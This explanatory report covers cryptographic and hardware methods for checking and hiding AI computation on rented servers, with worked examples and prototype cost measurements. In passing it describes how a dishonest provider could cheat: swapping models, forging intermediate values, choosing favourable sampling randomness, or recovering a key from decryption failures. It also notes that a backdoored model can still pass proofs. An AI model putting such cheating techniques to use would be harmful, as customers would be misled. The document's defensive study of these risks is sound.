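AFTUNE's spot checks repeat only part of the provider's computation, so they can miss changes to the rest. Cryptographers have developed ways to check an entire computation with much less work than repeating it would take, and other ways to let a provider compute on data it cannot read. Both kinds of method are proven to work even against a provider that does its best to cheat, as long as certain assumptions are true. A customer that uses them has to trust those assumptions instead of the provider.

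### Checking a matrix product

Most of an AI model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a provider multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns the answer *C*. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check *C* without redoing the multiplication. The customer picks a column of random numbers, *x*, and checks whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*. It can compute *A*(*Bx*) without multiplying *A* by *B*, because it multiplies *B* by *x* first and then *A* by the result. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) introduces its subject with this method.

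Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. The customer picks *x* = (2, 3) and finds that *Bx* is (28, 38) and *A*(*Bx*) is (104, 236), while *Cx* is (104, 239). The second numbers differ, so the customer rejects the answer.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications, and the check takes 3*n*². With *n* = 8,192, that is about 550 billion multiplications for the ordinary method and 201 million for the check, or roughly 2,700 times fewer. This ratio grows in proportion to *n*.

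The customer does this arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. In the example, the wrong answer would pass only if the second number in *x* happened to be 0, which has a chance of 1/*p*. Any other wrong answer has at most the same chance of passing. If *C* is wrong, at least one entry in some row is wrong. Whatever the other numbers in *x* are, only one value of the number that multiplies this entry makes the row's errors cancel out. With *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, a wrong product passes less than once in two quintillion attempts, however the provider chose it.

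The provider must not know *x* before it returns *C*. If it had known that *x* would be (2, 3), it could have returned (46, 48) as the second row, which is wrong but passes the check.

Rounding causes more trouble in practice, because even an honestly computed *C* would usually fail an exact test. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) point out in *Game of Coding* that most methods for proving a computation correct need exact arithmetic, which makes ordinary AI operations awkward to express. A developer can convert its model to whole numbers, but this changes the model slightly. Freivalds' test also covers only one product. A model computes many, with other operations in between, so the customer would need every intermediate result to test them all.

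### From one product to a whole program

In an interactive proof, the provider states its answer and the customer then asks it randomly chosen questions. An honest provider can always convince the customer, and a dishonest one almost always fails, whatever it tries. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published an interactive proof for outsourced computation in 2008. It relies on an older procedure called sum-check, which verifies the total of a huge number of terms.

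Thaler gives a small example using the formula *g* = 2*a*³ + *ac* + *bc*. The provider claims that its values for all eight ways of setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 or 1 add up to 12.

1. The provider adds up the terms over *b* and *c* only, leaving *a* open, and sends the result: 8*a*³ + 2*a* + 1. The customer checks that the values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. It then picks a random value for *a*, say 2, where the formula gives 69.
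2. With *a* fixed at 2, the provider sends 34 + *b*. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The customer picks *b* = 3, which gives 37.
3. The provider sends 16 + 5*c*. The values 16 and 21 add up to 37. The customer picks *c* = 6, which gives 46, and works out *g* for 2, 3 and 6 itself. The result is also 46, so it accepts.

Now suppose the provider claims 13. It needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, such as 8*a*³ + 3*a* + 1. At *a* = 2 this gives 71, but the true value is 69, so the provider has a new false claim to defend. This continues each round until the customer calculates the last value for itself and finds the error, unless one of the random picks is a point where the provider's false formula agrees with the true one. Two different formulas of degree *d* (the highest power in them) agree at no more than *d* points, so over *v* rounds the chance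 that the false claim goes undetected is at most *vd*/*p*. The customer can check a sum over 30 variables, which has more than a billion terms, in 30 rounds.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum apply this to a program written as layers of additions and multiplications. Each layer's results define a polynomial, a formula like the ones above. The customer starts from the claimed output and uses sum-check to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about a single value of the next layer's polynomial. The last claim is about the input, which the customer already has and can check directly. This is much stronger than checking one random operation in each layer, because changing a single result changes that layer's polynomial at almost every point. A check at a random point will therefore almost certainly expose the change.

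The customer's work grows with the size of the input, plus the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of operations. For a billion operations in 100 layers, the second part is about 3,000, to within a small factor. But the program's wiring has to be regular, as it is in matrix multiplication, or the customer has to work through it in advance. The provider's extra work grew much faster than the program itself in the 2008 version, but *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* reduces it to a constant multiple of the original computation for sufficiently regular programs.

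The guarantee holds even against a provider with unlimited computing power, but it convinces only the customer that asked the questions. A hospital could not use a record of the exchange to persuade a regulator, because anyone who knows the questions in advance can invent suitable answers.

### Short proofs that anyone can check

A succinct proof replaces the conversation with a single short message. The provider first commits to all its intermediate results by sending a short fingerprint of them. It then generates the customer's questions itself by running everything it has sent so far through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. The provider can't choose its answers to suit the questions, because changing an answer changes the questions that follow. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the proof.

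This convenience weakens the guarantee. Proofs of false statements exist, and security depends on nobody having enough computing power to find one. The chance that each attempt at cheating succeeds must also be far smaller than in a conversation, where the customer would notice repeated failures, because a provider working alone can discard a million failures and send the one success. Some systems also depend on a setup procedure that produces a secret number, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs.

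Many of these proofs can be made zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the statement is true. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and prove that each answer came from those weights without revealing them. Zero-knowledge protects the secrets of whoever writes the proof, so it doesn't stop the provider from reading the hospital's notes.

The customer and provider must first agree on which model they mean, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. A customer can't store a large model just to check answers, so it keeps the model's fingerprint and relies on someone else to confirm that it belongs to the right model. If an auditor confirms this, the proofs prevent what Anchuri and colleagues call fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves a biased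 one to everyone else.

Full proofs take a lot of computation for large models, so Anchuri and colleagues propose checking a sample. The provider commits to the output of every artificial neuron. The customer picks one neuron in the last layer and checks its value against the weights and the values that fed into it, then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, working back to the original prompt. They chose to check a path rather than isolated neurons because they found that a substituted model often differs noticeably only in its late layers, so a check on an early neuron would pass. In their experiments, the path test always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently from the promised one. This experimental evidence is much weaker than a theorem covering every possible form of cheating. The test also reveals some of the model's internal values to the customer.

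A customer who uses two providers, at least one of them honest, can also check their work with little computation. If their answers differ, each provider commits to its intermediate results, and the customer searches for the first step where they disagree. Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. The customer then recomputes only the disputed step. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues warn that the procedure would treat tiny rounding differences between honest providers as cheating.

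### Computing on encrypted data

Unlike every method so far, homomorphic encryption hides the data from the provider. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that a provider might compute on encrypted data without the key, but nobody found a secure way to run arbitrary programs on it until Craig Gentry did in 2009. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (2010), van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues built a version from ordinary whole numbers.

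The secret key is an odd number, *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the customer picks random numbers *q* and *r* and computes

*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*.

To decrypt, the customer divides *c* by *p*. The remainder, 2*r* + *m*, is the noise, and it is even if *m* is 0 and odd if *m* is 1.

Let *p* be 101. With *q* = 7 and *r* = 2, the number 712 encrypts 1, because 712 = 707 + 5. With *q* = 9 and *r* = 1, 912 also encrypts 1, because 912 = 909 + 3. A provider that knows neither the key nor the bits can still compute with them:

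| Provider's operation | Noise | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 912 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 712 × 912 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| The product × 712 | 75 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| The result × 712 again | 375 | 72 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is 0 because the scheme works with single bits, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and the carry is lost. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to build any program. Multiplying two bits gives "and", and adding 1 to a bit gives "not".

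The last row fails because the noise has grown larger than the key. Dividing 375 by 101 leaves 72, and we can no longer tell whether the noise was odd. This example uses only positive noise and remainders from 0 to 100. Van Dijk and colleagues also allow negative noise and measure the distance to the nearest multiple of *p*, so in their version the noise must stay below *p*/2 and the third row would already fail.

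The noise also makes the scheme secure. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 707 and 909, and anyone could find their greatest common divisor, 101, with Euclid's algorithm. The noise leaves an attacker with only near-multiples of *p*. Nobody knows an efficient way to find *p* from these if the numbers are large enough, and van Dijk and colleagues proved that breaking the encryption is as hard as solving that problem.

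To make *q* "large enough", Gentry suggests in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* giving it λ⁵ binary digits, where λ sets the level of security. Taken literally, that means a single encrypted bit would fill about four gigabytes at the common level of λ = 128. The public key that lets other people encrypt was even bigger, and *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers with Shorter Public Keys* calls it "too large for any practical system" before describing a smaller one. Researchers working on AI now use other schemes that pack many numbers into each ciphertext, but noise limits those schemes too.

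### Refreshing a ciphertext

In 2009, Gentry found a way to remove the noise without revealing the data. Decryption removes noise, but the provider can't be given the key. Because decryption is itself a program, and a homomorphic scheme can run programs on encrypted inputs, the provider can run decryption using an encrypted copy of the key.

The customer creates a second key and uses it to encrypt the first one. The provider takes a noisy ciphertext, encrypts its digits under the second key as well, and runs the decryption program on the encrypted ciphertext and the encrypted first key. The result is the original bit, encrypted only under the second key. The new ciphertext contains only the noise from running the decryption program, so if that program is short enough, the provider can perform at least one more operation before refreshing again.

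In the example, the provider would have to refresh at a noise of 75, before the multiplication that causes the failure. Refreshing afterwards would only produce a clean encryption of the wrong bit. (A key as small as 101 leaves far too little room to do this in reality.)

Gentry compares the method to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so a worker puts the box inside a second box that already contains the first one's key, opens it there and carries on with fresh gloves. This works only if opening a box takes less than a minute.

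At first, the decryption program was too long. It had to divide by *p*, and with such long numbers the division alone created more noise than the scheme can tolerate. The customer therefore publishes a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to almost exactly 1/*p*, and keeps secret which ones. The provider multiplies the ciphertext by every number on the list before the decryption program runs. The program then only has to add up a few of the results, which keeps the noise within the limit. Security now also depends on nobody being able to work out which numbers on the list add up to almost 1/*p*.

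A long computation needs either a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, or a single key encrypted under itself. The single key is more convenient, but it requires the further assumption that encrypting a key under itself is safe. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits this in his scheme, but noted that its safety is typically difficult to prove.

### What encryption leaves exposed

The provider can't take shortcuts that depend on the data. Searching a sorted list normally means looking at only a few entries, but if the provider skipped the rest, it would learn that they were irrelevant. It must therefore process everything, and the customer must fix the length of the answer in advance. Gentry points out that a customer can speed up the search by giving up some privacy. If it reveals that the files it wants are in a particular 1% of its data, the provider only has to search that 1%.

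Some information leaks even when prompts are encrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for running models on encrypted prompts, lets the provider see which model a user queries, how long the prompt is and how many tokens the model generates. It also keeps the weights unencrypted on the server, so it would hide the hospital's notes from both the developer and the cloud provider but leave the developer's weights as exposed to the cloud provider as before. If the weights were encrypted too, an ordinary scheme would require the same key for the notes and the weights, because the provider can combine only ciphertexts made under the same key. Whoever held that key could decrypt both.

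Encryption also does not stop the provider from altering the result. In the example, the provider can add 1 to 712 without knowing what 712 means. The remainder of 713 is 6, so the customer decrypts 0 instead of 1. A hospital that received data altered this way would get no warning when decrypting it.

A malicious provider might even recover the key if it can see how the customer reacts. Suppose it returns 712, 714, 716 and so on, and can tell from the customer's behaviour whether each one decrypts to 1. The decrypted result changes between 806 and 808, so a multiple of *p* must be 807 or 808. Finding the next multiple the same way is enough to work out *p*. Real schemes are more complicated but carry the same general danger, so a customer should be careful about automatically reporting failed decryptions to the provider.

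Gennaro, Gentry and Parno showed in 2010 how to hide the data and check the result together, without repeated exchanges between the customer and the provider. The customer first turns the program into a scrambled circuit in which every wire has two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. For each input, the provider receives the matching strings and uses them to work out one string for every later wire, without knowing which bit it stands for. The final string gives the customer the answer and also proves it is correct, because the provider has never seen the string for any other answer and can't guess it.

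A scrambled program is normally safe for only one input, since a second run would reveal more of the strings. Gennaro and colleagues therefore encrypt the input strings homomorphically, with a new key each time, and the provider runs the scrambled program on the encrypted strings. Scrambling takes about as much work as running the program, so the customer benefits only if it uses the program many times. The customer also has to know the program, so the scheme suits a developer that rents machines for its own model better than a hospital that never sees the weights of the model it uses. The customer must also hide from the provider whether it accepted an answer, because a provider that can test its guesses may gradually learn the secret strings.

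### Splitting the data between parties

Secure multiparty computation hides data by dividing it between several parties that compute together. In a common form, the owner splits each number into random shares. Suppose two hospitals want to add their patient counts, 20 and 30, without revealing either to the two servers that do the addition. All parties keep only the last three digits of every result. The first hospital splits 20 into 657 and 363, which add up to 1,020, and the second splits 30 into 188 and 842. Each server receives one share from each hospital, so it sees only random numbers. One server adds 657 and 188 to get 845, and the other adds 363 and 842 to get 205. These results add up to 1,050, so the total is 50.

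Multiplication is harder, because each server would need the other's shares. The servers can solve this with three prepared numbers, *u*, *v* and their product *uv*, that they also hold only as shares. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal the differences *d* = *x* − *u* and *e* = *y* − *v*, which disclose nothing because *u* and *v* are random. They then use the identity

*xy* = *uv* + *dv* + *eu* + *de*.

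Each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side from what it already has. With *x* = 20, *y* = 30, *u* = 7 and *v* = 11, the differences are 13 and 19, and the sum is 77 + 143 + 133 + 247 = 600. The servers have to exchange messages for every such step, so a model with many layers needs a fast connection between them.

All this is private only if the servers don't collude. If their operators compare 657 with 363, they learn the first hospital's number. Homomorphic encryption does not need this assumption, as Jayashankar and colleagues note. Some protocols keep the data private even if all the parties but one collude. A hospital that acts as one of the parties therefore need not trust anyone else to keep its notes private, but it has to do a large share of the computing.

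Concentration makes the assumption less safe. Two companies with separate owners may rent their servers from the same hyperscaler, which could then read both sets of shares in memory. One government may also be able to order both companies to hand over their shares. A customer that relies on two providers to check each other has a similar problem, so it would have to find out who owns the machines each provider uses and which country's laws apply to them.

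The result itself can also reveal secrets. A hospital that contributed 20 and learns that the total is 50 knows that the other hospital contributed 30. No protocol can prevent this, because it follows from the answer the parties agreed to compute.

### What the hospital would and would not get

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example sends its notes to a model on rented machines, and the provider is malicious.

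| Method | Could the provider read the notes? | Would the hospital detect a summary the agreed model did not produce? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Yes | Almost certainly | The provider can't predict the questions |
| Succinct proof | Yes | Almost certainly | Forging a proof takes too much computing power |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | The key stays secret and the underlying problem is hard |
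| Secure multiparty computation | Not without enough of the other parties' shares | Only with added checks | The parties don't collude |

Combining homomorphic encryption with a proof would give the hospital both protections, but it would also have to bear both costs.

Even a perfect proof does not show whether the agreed model is safe or accurate. If a developer publishes the fingerprint of a model with a backdoor, the provider can correctly prove that a harmful answer came from that model. A proof for a language model must also cover the randomness used to pick each word. If the provider controls that randomness, it can run the agreed model many times and return the summary it likes best.

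The theorems also apply only to the protocols as written, not to the software and computers that run them. A programming error can leave out one of the checks, and an intruder on the hospital's own computers can read the notes before the hospital encrypts them.

None of these methods can force a provider to return a result, so a hospital that rejects a false summary still has no summary. Redundancy helps if enough other providers are honest, but Akbari Nodehi and colleagues point out that unless most of the machines are honest, an attacker can make a system that combines their results reject everything. A customer that keeps a second copy of its service elsewhere also needs a copy of the model that the first provider can't withhold.

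## What encrypted and provable AI computation costs: measurements on prototypes

Cryptographic methods protect a customer only if they are practical to run. In 2024, proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a single token took up to 15 minutes, as Jin and colleagues note. By late 2026, researchers had proved the output of a 400-billion-parameter model and run an eight-billion-parameter model on encrypted prompts. These systems are prototypes, and nearly all the measurements come from the people who built them.

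### Why language models are a hard case

A language model alternates multiplications with other functions, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Cerium, the system for encrypted prompts introduced earlier, can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers, so engineers must approximate softmax, division and square roots with polynomials. A more accurate polynomial needs more multiplications, each of which adds noise. Proof systems often look up the values in a table instead, but one recent system needs about 108 billion lookups for a request of 4,096 tokens.

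Rounding is a problem mainly for proofs. Chips normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where the result depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and then all the text after it. A proof needs a single correct answer, so most systems convert the model to whole numbers with fixed rounding rules. They also have to keep those numbers small. If a system does arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, larger totals wrap around, and a dishonest provider could use this to pass off a wrong result.

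These problems are worse for larger models. The weights of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, would fill 112 terabytes in the form that encrypted computation requires.

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write its reply one token at a time. Any delay per step is therefore repeated for every word or two of the answer.

### Running a model on encrypted prompts

Jayashankar and colleagues first released Cerium in December 2025 and presented it at a conference in September 2026. Running on Cerium with a single NVIDIA B200 chip, Llama 3 8B took 241 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens and produce the first token of its answer. Without encryption, a single B200 took 0.02 seconds, so encryption multiplied the computing time by about 12,000. Using eight B200s reduced the encrypted time to 43 seconds. BERT-Base, a much smaller and older language model,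 took 8.8 seconds with encryption on eight chips and 0.005 seconds without encryption on one.

Much of this time goes into refreshing ciphertexts to remove noise. Llama 3 8B needed 5,890 refreshes for its one token, and BERT-Base needed 997. In a separate test, one refresh took 14.5 milliseconds on a single B200. If every refresh took that long, refreshing would account for about a third of Llama's single-chip time and half of BERT's.

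Cerium stored repeated values in the weights only once, which reduced them from 112 terabytes to 982 gigabytes without losing any information. The server also needs special keys to compute on a customer's ciphertexts, and these typically take up 10 to 50 gigabytes. Uploading them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a customer between 80 seconds and almost seven minutes. The server can reuse the keys for many requests, and the measured times do not include preparing them.

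The encryption did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which was 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's accuracy is less certain, because the prompt limit was too short for the standard tests, so Jayashankar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead.

Cerium assumes an honest-but-curious provider, so a malicious one could return a wrong answer. It also generates only the first token. Generating more would require an efficient way to store and reuse encrypted results from earlier tokens, which Jayashankar and colleagues leave to future work. They think the delay would be acceptable for jobs such as estimating genetic risk for a hospital, but too long for most interactive services. Cerium can't yet produce the summaries of long notes that the hospital in the earlier example wants.

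Secure multiparty computation replaces some of the arithmetic on ciphertexts with messages between the parties. BOLT, which combines the two methods, takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base on 128 tokens even over a fast local network, according to Jayashankar and colleagues. That is about ten times as long as Cerium takes, although Cerium ran on eight B200 GPUs.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that a customer can use privacy-preserving methods to check the provider's work as well as to hide its own data. Its protocols work with either multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption. Both add a lot of overhead to an ordinary run, and with multiparty computation much of that overhead is communication between the parties.

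### Full proofs of a model's answers

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a full proof for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The proof covers every layer, the choice of each token and the decision to stop generating. It took 92.5 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 for 4,096 tokens, of which the model generated only the last 16. The same whole-number model took 1.86 seconds without a proof, so the proof took about 50 times as long. It took about 90 times as long as a faster, ordinary server.

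The prover used 37 gigabytes of the chip's memory and 101 gigabytes of the computer's. The proof was 135 megabytes, and one processor core could check it in 19 seconds without the model's weights. The proof cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proving a sequence four times as long took 398 seconds, so the time per token hardly increased.

Converting the model to whole numbers made it somewhat worse. On Wikipedia articles, its most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider would have to serve the converted model to any customer who might later ask for a proof, because the original would often give a different answer.

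The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so they are suitable only for open-weight models. Those can already be checked more simply. The whole-number model always gives the same answer when the request and the random numbers used to pick tokens are the same. Anyone with the weights and a similar chip could therefore check an answer by rerunning the request in about two seconds, so the proof is mainly useful to people without such a chip.

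Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these proofs. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, or one request of 1,024 tokens about every nine seconds. The computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

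The proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. Anthropic also needed 39 minutes to prepare the model, but this covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

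FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time. By default, each proof checks one token, the most likely one to follow the text before it. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but with a looser rule. Solberg points out that a reply the provider has cut short would pass as complete. Infobae adds that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later work.

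The looser rule is necessary because of rounding. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising because the two versions disagreed on 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in a thousand. A failed exact check would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the provider had cheated, unless the provider had promised to serve the whole-number version.

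In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem by proving the answers of models as providers normally run them. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not finished showing that this version of the proof hides the weights. The aim is closer to what commercial services need, but the result is much further from practical use than Anthropic's.

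A provider could do less computing by proving only some answers. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in a hundred would add about 50% to the total. The customer would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, because otherwise the provider could behave honestly only when it expected a check. This would work well against a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model, but badly against one that alters a single important reply.

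### Lighter checks

Anchuri and colleagues' path checks take milliseconds to prepare instead of minutes, but the proofs are somewhat larger than full cryptographic proofs. They tested the checks on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. The SaTML conference accepted the work in 2026.

The scheme's formal guarantee applies only when a provider uses a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one. It doesn't cover a model with a hidden backdoor, which might behave almost identically until it receives the trigger. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge the intermediate values for a false answer, and the checks caught these attempts. They conjecture that forgery is hard in general, but have not proved it. They consider the scheme best suited to audits with many requests, or to providers that would face a penalty if caught.

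AFTUNE, which spot-checks fine-tuning, can check inference in the same way, treating each group of layers as a block. The secure hardware is on the provider's premises and loads only one block at a time, so the customer can check a large model without ever seeing its weights.

AFTUNE runs the main work on ordinary chips at nearly full speed. Jin and colleagues tested it on several open-weight models and describe the added training time as low. The provider must also store the numbers at the edges of each block, and larger groups of layers reduce this storage. But each group must fit in the secure memory, and smaller groups make a change more likely to be detected when the customer checks the same share of the work. AFTUNE doesn't stop the provider from reading the customer's data.

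### Handing over only the multiplications

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, divides the work differently. An untrusted server multiplies the model's matrices, which is most of the computation, and the customer's own computer handles softmax and the other functions that are awkward for cryptography. The matrices have to be public, so the method works only with open-weight models.

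To hide its input, the customer adds random-looking numbers called a mask. Suppose the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The customer adds the mask (10, 20) and sends (15, 26). The server multiplies this by the matrix and returns (67, 149). The customer subtracts the product of the matrix and the mask, (50, 110), which leaves (17, 39), the product of the matrix and the original input. Calculating the mask's product from scratch would take as much work as the original multiplication, so Maverick builds each mask from a few columns of a public table. The products for these columns are already available, so the customer only has to combine them. The mask isn't truly random, but under a standard cryptographic assumption the server cannot distinguish it from one that is.

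The customer also has to check the answers. Freivalds' method saves no work here, because a model generating text multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers. Checking a few random entries of the result would take less computation, but would usually miss a single wrong entry. Merbaum and colleagues therefore first apply an error-correcting code, which combines the entries so that one mistake affects many of the combined values. A few random checks are then very likely to find it.

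A customer that only wants to check the answers can send its prompt openly. The server then runs the whole model and streams the results of its multiplications, and the customer repeats the other steps. Over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, a laptop without a graphics chip received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte graphics chip received 24 to 33. At 33 tokens per second, the connection can carry at most about four megabytes per token, while the token itself is a few bytes of text. FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, without batching requests.

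Merbaum and colleagues also report that the two computers generated text with Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times as fast as they could alone. This comparison favors Maverick because the model didn't fit in either computer's memory. Customers would learn more about the overhead of the checks from a comparison with an ordinary hosted service.

Hiding the prompt requires an exchange of messages for each round of multiplications. In a model with 64 layers and two exchanges per layer, a delay of 10 milliseconds per exchange would add more than a second per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore tested this mode with chips linked directly inside a data centre, where a trusted chip sends work to untrusted ones. The trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token on Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 43 for MOSAIC, a similar system that also hides the weights but doesn't check the results. A distant hospital would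 first need a trusted chip in the provider's building, so it would again depend on secure hardware.

### Training

Proofs of training are far behind proofs of inference. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and a weight update, and a full proof would have to cover both at every step of the run. VeriLoRA, the proof system for training that Jin and colleagues discuss, covers only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The largest model covered this way has about 13 billion parameters. AFTUNE can check full fine-tuning, but it relies on samples and secure hardware.

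Neither method is close to handling the original training of a leading model. Sable's proof of inference costs 50 times as much as the inference itself. At that ratio, a proof of training for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million to train, would cost about $3.9 billion. The real ratio for training could be higher or lower, but it would have to fall enormously before a developer would pay for a proof.

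### The results together

| System | What the researchers ran | With protection | For comparison | Effect on the model | What a provider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt, first token only, eight B200s | 43 s | 0.02 s on one B200 | Tested only on multiple-choice questions | Alter the answer |
| Cerium | BERT-Base, 128 tokens, eight B200s | 8.8 s | 0.005 s on one B200 | Same accuracy | Alter the answer |
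| BOLT | BERT-Base, 128 tokens, local network | 91 s | 8.8 s with Cerium | – | Alter the answer |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 1.86 s without a proof | 8.3% higher perplexity | Read the prompt |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 1,024-token requests in batches, one H100 | About 9 s per request | 72–94 times ordinary GPU time | First choice differs in 7–9% of positions | Read the prompt |
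| Path checks by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds | Minutes for a full proof | – | Read the prompt; use a very similar model |
| AFTUNE | Fine-tuning and inference on several open-weight models | Low added training time | Ordinary training | None | Read the data; alter unchecked blocks |
| Maverick, checks only | Llama 4, laptop or desktop, 1 Gb/s | 7–33 tokens per second | Neither computer can run it alone | 0.2% change in perplexity | Read the prompt |
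| Maverick, with masks | Qwen2.5-72B, linked H200s | 19–27 ms per token on the trusted side | 43 ms with MOSAIC | At most 0.04% change in perplexity | Learn the model and length of the text |

We can't rank the systems by these times. Cerium takes 43 seconds to generate one token after a short prompt, while Sable's 92.5 seconds cover thousands of tokens, nearly all of them in the prompt. FlashProve's time per request depends on processing 24 requests together. The baselines also differ, since Sable's factor of 50 is relative to its own whole-number model and FlashProve's factor is relative to a fast commercial-style server.

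Solberg tried to compare the two full proof systems by dividing each system's time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters used per token. By this measure, FlashProve took about as long on Llama 4 as Sable took on ordinary models. Sable took 6 to 11 times as long on a model that, like Llama 4, uses only some of its parameters for each token. FlashProve also hid the weights, but Sable handled much longer texts.

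### What the developers' own tests can't show

Developers choose what to include in their timings. Solberg left out 24 minutes of preparation, which is reasonable because each new machine needs it only once. Merbaum and colleagues left out the time to create the masks. That is harder to justify, because every private request needs new ones. A busy service would have to create masks as fast as it used them, so its speed over a whole day could be much lower than the measured speed.

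The security tests are even more limited. Song's software rejected all 14 kinds of cheating in its test set, and Sable rejected deliberately forged data, but the tests cover only attacks that the developers thought of. For FlashProve, Anthropic also used a program called Lean to check the protocol's mathematical proofs, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. An error in the code could let a false proof through even if the theorem is correct.

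Outside researchers have previously found security flaws that measurements of speed or accuracy would not have revealed. Merbaum and colleagues showed that one version of Slalom at the Carnival, an earlier masking system, could leak information about the input it was meant to hide. They also note that other researchers broke the main protections in VERITAS, a system for checking encrypted computations.

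## Secure hardware against its own operator: how it works and laboratory attacks on it

Trusted execution environments require far less computation than full proofs or homomorphic encryption. They usually slow a model by only a few per cent, because the chips still compute on ordinary decrypted numbers and the hardware just stops the machine's operator from accessing them. But the customer has to trust the companies that made the chips and assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, which sits in the provider's building.

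*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that the main products protect different amounts of software. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a customer can move existing software into one without rewriting it, but has to trust that machine's operating system too. Engineers often call any such protected area an enclave. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP can't protect data in the memory of an accelerator, which does most of a large model's computation. NVIDIA offers that protection on the H100 and later chips. A secured AI server therefore typically combines an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA accelerators, and the customer depends on both makers.

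In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders that Forough and colleagues cite, 18% of organisations had the technology in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

### From start-up to the key

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, worked out with Anthropic how the parts would fit together in an AI service. Suppose a developer has stored its encrypted weights with a cloud provider and wants a rented server to run the model without letting the provider see the weights.

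The process begins with a measured start-up. The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software before running it, from the first start-up code to the program that will load the model. The provider can still start altered software but can't later pass it off as the original, because its measurement would differ.

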